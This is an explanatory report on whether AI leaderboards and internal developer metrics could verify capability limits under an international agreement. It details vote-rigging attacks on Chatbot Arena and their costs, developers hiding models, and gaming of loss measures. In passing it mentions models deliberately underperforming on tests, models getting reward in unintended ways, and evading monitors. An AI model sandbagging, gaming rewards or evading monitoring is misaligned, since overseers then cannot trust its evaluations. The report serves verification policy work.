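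They then added false votes to records of about 1.7 million real ones, assuming that the attacker recognized the model 95% of the time. Moving a model up or down one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Reaching first place took more:

| Model | Starting rank | Real votes | False votes to reach first | Battles the attacker must start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
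| GPT-4o | 3 | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The last column is so much larger because any one model appeared in only about 1.5% of battles, and the simulated attacker didn't vote in the rest. A defender can therefore watch for people who start thousands of battles but vote in few of them.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could also use battles that don't include the target model. Because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, a vote between two models can change a third model's rank. For example, if the model one place above the target loses to another model, its score falls and the target may overtake it.

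Their simulation also used about 1.7 million past votes, covering 129 models. They found that hundreds of new votes could raise a model's rank. With 20,000 new votes, a little over 1% of the total, the target model rose about four places on average when the attacker voted only in the target's own battles, and about ten when the attacker voted in every battle. In one test, the target rose five or six places without taking part in any new battles.

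The ten-place figure is for an attacker who always knows which models are answering. When the attacker couldn't identify them in half the battles, the gain fell to between four and six places. On answers from the live site, Min and colleagues' classifier correctly named the model for 328 of 360, though these came from only three models. Their most detailed tests started from 92nd place, so they are a poor guide to the top of the ranking.

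### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) later tested the same weakness by removing existing votes instead of adding false ones. They searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes from the GPT-4 era, removing just two moved one version of GPT-4 past another into first place.

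Both votes were losses by the second-placed GPT-4 to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. If a model is expected to beat an opponent 90% of the time, one loss lowers its score about nine times as much as one win raises it. So it can take fewer false votes to pull a leading model down than to push it further up.

Removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model, mainly because the two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied. In the same analysis, removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games changed the top team. A verifier who ignored differences within the error bars would avoid most of this problem, but not all of it. Huang, Shen and colleagues also found rankings in which one model led alone even after allowing for error bars, but lost that position when they removed a small fraction of the votes. Error bars don't account for an attacker, or a search for the worst case, choosing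 the votes that most affect the ranking.

MT-bench, an older comparison with 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The questions and judges may partly explain this, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and the gap at the top may have been wider.

Careless voters can also distort a ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal found that poor votes could corrupt the results if they made up 10% of the total, whether the voters were hostile or inattentive. In their case study, two models moved by up to five places when 10% of the votes were random.

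Arena is much larger now than when these studies were done. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), published in November, puts the main text ranking at more than 5 million votes, but some specialized rankings, such as those for code and search, at around 100,000. The researchers think their attacks would work on the smaller rankings and would need more votes on the large one. They found no evidence that the number of false votes needed grows exponentially with a ranking's size. That fits the arithmetic above, in which it grows in proportion to the number of real votes. A new model is also exposed on the large ranking, because the number of false votes needed to move it depends mostly on how many votes that model has, not on the ranking's total.

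*Leaderboard Hacking* also covers attacks that don't need a dishonest vote. An attacker could favor prompts in languages that suit the target model, or nominate more models whose presence helps it. Filters that look for strange voting would probably miss both.

### What the defenses cost an attacker

Huang, Nasr and colleagues wrote the cost of an attack as

cost = (N/m) × a + N × c + d

where N is the number of actions (battles started or votes cast), m the number allowed per account, a the price of an account, c the cost of each action and d the one-time cost of learning to recognize the model. N/m is rounded up to a whole number of accounts. With no defenses, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing, which leaves only d. They put that at $440.

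Limits per user reduce m. If each account could start only 50 battles in total, the 45,000 battles needed to put Gemini first would take 900 accounts. Requiring users to log in raises a, because each account then needs an email address, a phone number or something similar. The two defenses work best together, since an attacker can get around a limit by creating more accounts if they are free. A drawback of requiring login is that people may use the site differently when they are not anonymous, which could affect the ranking.

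Human checks such as CAPTCHAs raise c, though attackers can pay services to solve them. Rejecting repeated prompts may raise it much more. The researchers estimated that an attacker would then spend about $2.20 on each new prompt. At that price, the Gemini attack would cost about $99,000, and lifting Claude from fifth place to first would cost about $453,000.

Detecting unusual voters forces an attacker to spread the votes over more accounts or to disguise them. The researchers tested a detector that flags a voting record if fewer than 1% of ordinary users would produce one at least as unusual. It caught attackers who voted at random in battles that didn't include their target model, but not those who followed the public ranking in those battles. Arena could catch more of the second group by publishing slightly altered scores, which would mislead anyone copying them. The altered scores would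 also mislead a verifier, so an agreement would need to give the verifier access to the true ones.

Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a confident prediction. At the strictest setting, which dropped any upset with less than a 30% chance, their two best attacks still raised a model by six and seven places. A filter like that also discards honest upsets, including those that would show a new model is better than its current score indicates.

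These defenses can make an attack that would otherwise cost $440 much more expensive, but they don't stop an attacker with enough money to hire many real people. Huang, Nasr and colleagues considered stopping such an attacker almost impossible.

### Arena's defenses in 2026

When the first study came out, Arena already had bot protection from the internet company Cloudflare, usage limits and a way of detecting malicious users. It was adding login and Google's reCAPTCHA. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns, and in January 2026 it applied its filters for poor data and revealed identities more consistently. The January change barely altered the rankings, which is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how much the votes that the filters miss affect them. Since March 2026 only the person who wrote a prompt has been able to vote on the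 resulting videos, whereas other members of Arena's Discord community could previously vote too.

The strength of the whole system is harder to judge because Arena's October policy describes no defenses against false votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, users may submit as many votes as they like, and only votes cast before the models' names appear affect the ranking. Keeping the details of defenses secret makes sense because attackers could use them, but it leaves governments with no way to judge the risk. TTS Arena, a separate site that ranks speech generators, is more open about its defenses. It excludes high-risk votes, looks for groups of accounts that favor one model, and recalculates the ranking after removing suspicious votes.

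Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a successful attack on the live site. In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempts. An anonymous forum user claimed to have rigged the ranking and made thousands of dollars betting on it. Arena disputed that the votes would have passed its filters, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a careful attack would look like ordinary voting and only Arena has the full records.

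Bettors have a motive to cast false votes. On the betting site Polymarket, people can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026, and the winner is whichever company leads Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on December 31. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, published by Castle, gives a case from music, though Castle sells bot detection and so has an interest in the threat. In June 2026 a song briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but the betting site Kalshi had already paid out. No public evidence links the streams to the bets. Castle also concedes that nobody knows what it would cost to manipulate Arena today.

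### Motives under an agreement

A government trying to cast suspicion on a rival could afford far more than a gambler. Even the $453,000 attack would cost less than half a percent of the price of a 10^26 FLOP training run, using MIRI's prices. If the attack led to an inquiry that delayed the rival by a few weeks, the government might consider the money well spent. It could also choose a model already close to the agreed limit, so that the false votes would only have to add the last few points.

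The possibility of fraud weakens the signal even if nobody commits it. Suppose a developer over the limit has a 40% chance of getting a suspiciously high score, and one within it has a 10% chance. A verifier who initially sees a 5% chance that a developer is over the limit would raise that estimate to about 17% after a high score. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that somebody fakes a high score, whether or not the developer is over the limit. The chances of a high score become 46% and 19%, and seeing one raises the verifier's estimate to only about 11%. A developer that had broken the agreement could also blame its rivals for the votes, and the verifier would struggle to show otherwise, because false votes for a model don't necessarily come from its developer.

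A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny might vote against its own model. It could recognize the model more easily than an outsider could, because it knows the training data and may have records of the answers. But false votes are a clumsy way to avoid scrutiny, because the developer already decides which model to release.

If the agreement set its limit relative to a reference model, parties might also have a reason to inflate that model's score, because doing so would give every developer more room. Reference models are likely to be older and to have many votes, so inflating their scores would take many false votes. For a model with 50,000 real votes against evenly matched opponents, a 100-point rise would take more than 19,000 false wins.

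### Why tests avoid the problem

Outsiders can't vote on a test result. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so a rival could change another developer's score only by interfering with the model, the test or the company running it. The part of its index that relies on comparisons uses chosen AI judges instead of the public. Such judges can be fooled, as Huang, Shen and colleagues note, but the developer whose model writes the answers could do that much more easily than a rival.

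Epoch AI takes results from many sources, so a false report could in principle get into the ECI. But its source would be identifiable, and someone could repeat the test. Arena's agent ranking is less well protected, because people can fake the praise, complaints and corrections it counts.

False votes raise a model's Arena score but don't change its test results, so if the score jumps suddenly with no matching rise elsewhere, a verifier has reason to examine the votes before accusing the developer. Tuning a model for Arena's users can produce the same mismatch, as it did with Llama 4 Maverick, and the verifier would need Arena's voting records to tell which had happened.

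## Unreleased models and results held back

A verifier can catch false votes by comparing a model's scores on several rankings, but a model that its developer never releases may not appear on any of them. Developers decide which models to release, and an agreement would give them new reasons to withhold their strongest ones.

### How a capability limit reverses the incentive

High scores now bring developers customers and press coverage, so some have tested many private variants or tuned a model for Arena's voters. Under a capability limit, the same scores could lead to an inquiry, and developers would benefit from making their models look weaker than they are.

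Whether a developer would rather avoid first place depends on how much an inquiry would cost it. Suppose first place is worth $100 million in extra sales, an inquiry would cost the developer $500 million in delays, and a very high score raises the chance of an inquiry from 5% to 50%. The score then adds $225 million in expected costs, so the developer would rather avoid it. If an inquiry cost only $50 million, the score would add $22.5 million and the developer would still want first place. Mild inquiries would therefore leave the rankings more informative than severe ones, though they would also deter less.

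Most companies would still have products to sell, so they would want the highest score that attracts no attention. If the agreement limited yearly gains, they would also want a high score just before it took effect, so that they had a smaller gain to explain afterwards.

The reversal changes which scores a verifier should believe. Today a low score is fairly credible because hardly any developer wants one. Under an agreement, a verifier would need to check low scores, while high scores would be more credible unless a rival had faked them. The inflated scores of 2025 show that developers respond to incentives and can change their scores, but not that scores would still be too high once a high score became a liability.

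### Ways to look weaker

The simplest way to keep a model off public leaderboards is not to release it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index a month later, GPT-6.1 Sol ranked third, but GPT-6.1 Astra, probably the stronger of the two, was not among the leaders.

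A developer can also release its best model late, or release a smaller or weaker one in the meantime. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's earlier trend, but did not offer it to the public. Nine days later it announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored close to that trend. Anyone judging by Opus 4.7 alone would have seen no change in the rate of progress.

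Restricting access hides a model from some rankings but not others. On October 28, 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, nine points above its predecessor, when only selected users could try it. Arena's rules would have kept it off the public ranking unless Google had committed to releasing it within two weeks. Google presumably let Artificial Analysis test the model because it wanted the score published. A developer trying to avoid attention would have no reason to allow such testing.

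A model could also deliberately do worse on a test than it is able to.

There is no sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google made these decisions to hide what they could build, but a developer concealing a violation could make the same decisions and give the same reasons. However, treating every unreleased model as suspicious under an agreement would discourage developers from holding back models that fail safety tests.

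### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence about the gap between internal and released models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's data and staff from August 12 to October 29. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR reviewed test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use inside the company, and interviewed about 15 employees. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

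This access was unusual but limited. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models. METR therefore depended on Anthropic's own scores for models that no outsider could check.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applied to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or another model can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

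The main published measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

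The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 would be too low.

Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) likewise describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and Anthropic offers outside evaluators access to it instead of publishing it. That may be reasonable for a company with competitors, but a government reading the assessment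 would have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

### A company's report against its own threshold

METR also had a rare chance to compare a developer's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup. The threshold is voluntary but close to a limit that governments might set.

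Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speedup from AI as significant but still less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, though a speedup above twofold seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

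An Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so.

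None of this shows an intent to mislead. Anthropic gave METR the private version, and its central estimate was below two. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 was far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and the public statement left that out. A verifier should expect similar omissions from any party, even an honest one, that reports on itself near a limit.

### What the public models showed

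Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), writes that the public models' scores could mean either that Anthropic's pace had increased or that the Mythos models were a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Adding the internal models made the second explanation untenable in his view, and raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

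The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is well within METR's error range. The internal models mattered more because they extended the data past the jump. A one-off jump and a lasting change of pace look alike until there are results from later models. Anthropic's April calculation had the same problem. It gave a speedup of 1.86 if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6.

Even with the internal models, a mixture of the two explanations remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at about 1.6 times the old rate also fitted well. The user leaned towards METR's figure of about two for the most recent months, but thought a figure of 1.5 was more likely for much of 2026.

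The assessment surprised many professional forecasters who had followed the public evidence closely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this much acceleration from AI "very unexpected". They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself published an estimate of at least 1.5. Experts therefore disagreed about what the public evidence meant until someone looked inside the company.

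Public tests may also become less useful as models improve. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Did Anthropic repeat OpenAI's change of pace?

After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. The 2024 acceleration in record ECI scores came mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but they showed a similar acceleration in late 2025, which is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal data.

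On this reading, each company's pace roughly doubled once. Anthropic may have benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because the agents were too weak then, so Anthropic's similar speedup can be explained without them.

METR partly agrees. It thinks much of the initial speedup in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, and it guessed that AI's share had reached perhaps 80% by October 2026. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. But Cotra says the reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI are among the redactions. As dprkay noticed, one Anthropic researcher favored a non-AI factor whose name the company removed.

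Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should be seeing a similar speedup with its own strong models. OpenAI's researchers were using about 900% more tokens than in July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled out. The objection is reasonable, but the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress. Researchers could make faster progress by choosing better experiments rather than running more, especially if computing power limits how many a company can run.

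The public evidence is probably not enough to decide between these explanations. The difference matters less for a limit on capability, because Anthropic's models improved faster under either explanation. It matters a great deal for an agreement meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development.

If nostalgebraist is right about the timing, a verifier should also track each developer separately, not only the record. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead and gaining 15.5 points a year when a rival doubles its pace to 29 points a year. The rival closes the gap at 13.5 points a year and takes about four and a half months to catch up, during which the record keeps rising at the old rate.

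### A score as a lower bound

Let C be the capability of the strongest model a developer has, and S the highest valid score among its public models, on the same scale. The public model is one of the developer's models, so

C ≥ S

A valid score is therefore a lower bound on what its developer can build. A score is invalid if it was inflated by leaked questions, tuning, lucky selection or false votes, or if the service passed questions to another company's model. To allow for measurement error, a verifier could use the bottom of the published range. For Gemini 3 Pro, the bottom of Epoch AI's range was 151.5, which is a fairly safe minimum for Google.

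A developer can't lower this minimum by releasing a weaker model later, because the earlier score still shows what it was able to build. If the minimum is above an agreed limit, the verifier has strong evidence that the developer exceeded it, though the model might predate the agreement. But a low S doesn't set an upper limit on C, because the developer may have a much stronger model that it uses only internally.

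How much reassurance a verifier can take from the absence of a high score depends on how likely a developer over the limit would be to publish one. Call that chance p. If a compliant developer never gets a score above the limit, seeing no such score multiplies the odds of a violation by 1 − p. Starting from a 5% chance of a violation, the results are:

| Chance that a developer over the limit would publish a score above it | Estimated chance of a violation after no such score |
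|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 0% | 5% |

Today, a company that sells its best models may be quite likely to publish their scores. Under an agreement, it would be less likely to publish the score of a model that violated the terms, because the score would expose the violation. The agreement would therefore weaken the signal its parties rely on.

Limits on yearly gains are also hard to verify from public scores. Each score is only a lower bound on the developer's best internal model, so the public gain can be smaller or larger than the real one. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves from 150 to 160 in a year, but it releases models scoring 150 and 152. Its public gain is 2 points instead of 10. Suppose another developer improves from 158 to 160 internally, but first releases a model scoring 150 and then its best. Its public gain is 10 points, although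 it improved by only 2. A verifier can use public scores to show that a developer has passed a fixed level, but needs internal records to know how much it improved in a year.

### Programmes that never enter a ranking

A military or intelligence programme has no customers to attract and little reason to submit a model to a public leaderboard. It could train a model in secret, test it on its own questions and use it only on government networks. For such a programme p is close to zero, so its absence from the rankings gives a verifier almost no information.

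Even when developers hold back models and results, rankings give a rough minimum for a government's AI capability. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a government with enough chips to run the strongest one has at least that capability and can train the model further. But this minimum is the same for every government with enough chips, so it can't help a verifier tell which of them is breaking an agreement.

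A country's secret programmes may also be more or less capable than its companies' public scores suggest. A government might use a company's unreleased model under contract, in which case the public score would understate the programme's capability. Or the programme might lack the company's staff and chips and be well behind it. A verifier would need to look for computing power, specialists and spending, which leaderboards don't show.

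Secret use inside a company poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. Staff may be able to do far more than customers with the same model. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that AI companies devote something like 10,000 times as much computing power to using their own models as ordinary users have. The figure is a loose guess, but a test run with a customer's computing power could miss a good deal of what the developer can do.

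### Does commercial pressure force release?

The best counterargument is that AI companies can't afford to withhold their strongest models for long, because a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute needs something to sell. If internal models reach the public within weeks or months, a leaderboard would still reveal a violation after that delay.

Evidence suggests that the gaps between unreleased and public models have been fairly short. dprkay found that two of the unreleased models on METR's graph had the same dates as public ones, with scores that differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the recent AECI rate of about 29 points a year, that difference equals about three weeks of progress. But METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. If it dated the public models the same way, the three-week estimate doesn't include the time between internal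 use and release.

Other cases took longer. Mythos Preview was announced about two months before Claude Fable 5, which is built on the later Mythos 5, appeared on the Artificial Analysis index in early June. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. These few cases support the claim that companies release a held-back model, or a comparable one, within months.

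A delay of a few months hides more capability when progress is fast:

| Delay before release | Progress hidden at 15.5 points a year | Progress hidden at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 2 months | 2.6 points | 4.8 points |
| 6 months | 7.8 points | 14.5 points |

The first rate is Epoch AI's for record ECI scores, and the second is for AECI, whose points may not be exactly the same size as ECI points. If a limit allowed 10 points a year, a six-month delay at the second rate would hide more than a full year's allowance. The developer could meanwhile use the hidden model to build the next one. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence, but a much smaller speedup would still make a model valuable to its developer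 without any customers.

All these delays also come from a period when developers gained from releasing strong models. Competition pushes a company to sell a model at least as good as its rivals' models, but not necessarily its best one. If an agreement held every rival to the same limit, a cheating company could sell a model just under that limit, lose few customers, and keep a stronger model for its own research. It would still look competitive and compliant on the leaderboard.

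## Measures taken inside the developers

Information about models that never appear in a ranking has to come from their developers. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published internal figures of this kind and proposed using them to slow frontier development, but they disagree about which figures to use.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed the common limits on OpenAI's behalf on November 22. His main measure is pretraining loss. A model in pretraining reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over n tokens is

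loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Perplexity is e raised to the loss. It is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 is a perplexity of about 2.5, and a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2. These values are low partly because OpenAI's test text is computer code, which is more predictable than prose.

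A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because likely tokens need fewer bits to store. Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a good compressor, and that other methods mainly make use of that intelligence.

A limit on loss doesn't go out of date the way a FLOP threshold does, because better algorithms lower loss just as extra compute does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute for roughly this reason. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

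Loss also helps with the timing problem that led MIRI to count compute, because a developer can measure it during training and stop before crossing a limit, whereas a public ranking needs a finished model. Test scores may be more predictable than people assumed, though. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law linked the training budget to accuracy on several popular tests, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stayed fixed. A limit on predicted scores might therefore also be possible, at least for pretraining.

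Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, which he did not specify, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

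OpenAI published the loss of 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of the released models. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 an ECI of 125.8 and GPT-5.2 an ECI of 152.0. A verifier who relied on loss alone would have missed this 26-point gain in capability, most of which came from reasoning training and other post-training.

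Loss could equally have overstated progress in 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166. That is 14 points above GPT-5.2 after about nine months, or 19 points a year. This is somewhat faster than the earlier rate of 15.5, but nowhere near seven times as fast. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed its method of calculation between the two figures. The improvement in pretraining may still have effects that haven't shown up in test scores.

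Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the bend was a measurement artifact and that OpenAI admitted its test set was small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change, and an artifact would have to be large to produce a sevenfold difference.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied on December 4. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it by how they train and measure, and a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

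His examples compare loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The first two columns of figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of the reply. The last column shows Epoch AI's public index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar to 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Similar to 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 | 134.1 |
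| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar to 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 to 129.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ECI of GPT-4o depends on its version.)

The three Claude models gained 10 points in eight months with almost no change in loss. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. Loss puts GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

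The same table gives Pachocki some support. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Loss seems to be a reasonable guide when post-training is similar, but the parties to an agreement can't assume that post-training will stay similar, especially if the agreement limits only pretraining.

Kaplan's third objection is that a developer at the loss limit can still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. The model may learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended, so the agreement could favor the stage of training that is harder to control. Lorica adds that developers could spend the pause finding better training methods, and loss would then fall quickly once the limit was lifted.

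Pachocki's proposal refers to "perplexity and other measurements", so these objections count against a limit on loss alone. Kaplan doesn't reject loss as a measure. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others.

### How developers can shift the loss

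Two models that predict text equally well can have different losses, because loss is averaged over tokens and models split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign add up to 900 for each. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's window, even though it predicts no better.

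Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy. Agreeing on which text to test on is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so, according to oaoage, outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves and not the values. Even the slopes depend on how each model splits text. Comparing percentage changes would avoid that problem, but the two companies would still be testing on different code.

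Testing on private code makes sense for research, because a model that has already seen the test text will predict it too well. But it means nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement. Outsiders also can't access the models as they were before reinforcement learning. An inspector would need access to those versions and a supply of new text that no developer had trained on. With both, the test would take little compute, because it only requires running the model.

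A developer under a limit would want its loss to look higher than it is. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily do this with only trivial harm to the capabilities it cares about. It could, for instance, move some of its best code from pretraining to a later stage, so that the model looked worse on code when the inspector measured it and caught up afterwards. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures are easier to game, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known set of text would be simple.

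A change of 0.02 equaled about eleven months of progress at OpenAI's earlier rate but only about seven weeks at its 2026 rate. Faster progress therefore makes a given amount of cheating less useful, provided the limit stays the same.

Loss data can cover models that don't appear in any ranking. OpenAI's curve included one unreleased model from November. Anthropic's included three, from August, September and November, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. Anthropic's November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Outsiders know these results only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

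### Anthropic's internal capability index

AECI avoids Kaplan's first objection because it scores finished models, so its scores reflect any gains from reinforcement learning. However, a developer learns the score only after much of the training is over.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method. According to *Epoch AI*, a page in an online collection of notes on AI, the internal version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link the two sets, so the scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI. If Anthropic's tests suited its own models, or the few linking results were unusual, every score that depends on the link would shift.

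The two indices agree to within 3 points for the seven models in the table. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, since both indices draw on much of the same public data. The scores of unreleased models depend on Anthropic's internal tests, and outsiders have nothing to compare those scores with.

Other developers can't train on those internal tests, which is an advantage over public ones. But Anthropic could tune its models to its own tests or choose tests that made a model look weaker. An agreement based on AECI would need someone else to choose the tests, or at least to approve changes to them.

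### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate, depends less on the developer. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025.

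The new rate is consistent with the public ECI. If a doubling still corresponds to about 5 ECI points, as it did when Epoch AI launched the index, 3.3 doublings a year come to about 17 points.

METR's estimates for single models can be very uncertain. In March 2026, Cotra gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the November rate. She explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, which should help, but measuring how long people take on a task that lasts weeks is slow and expensive.

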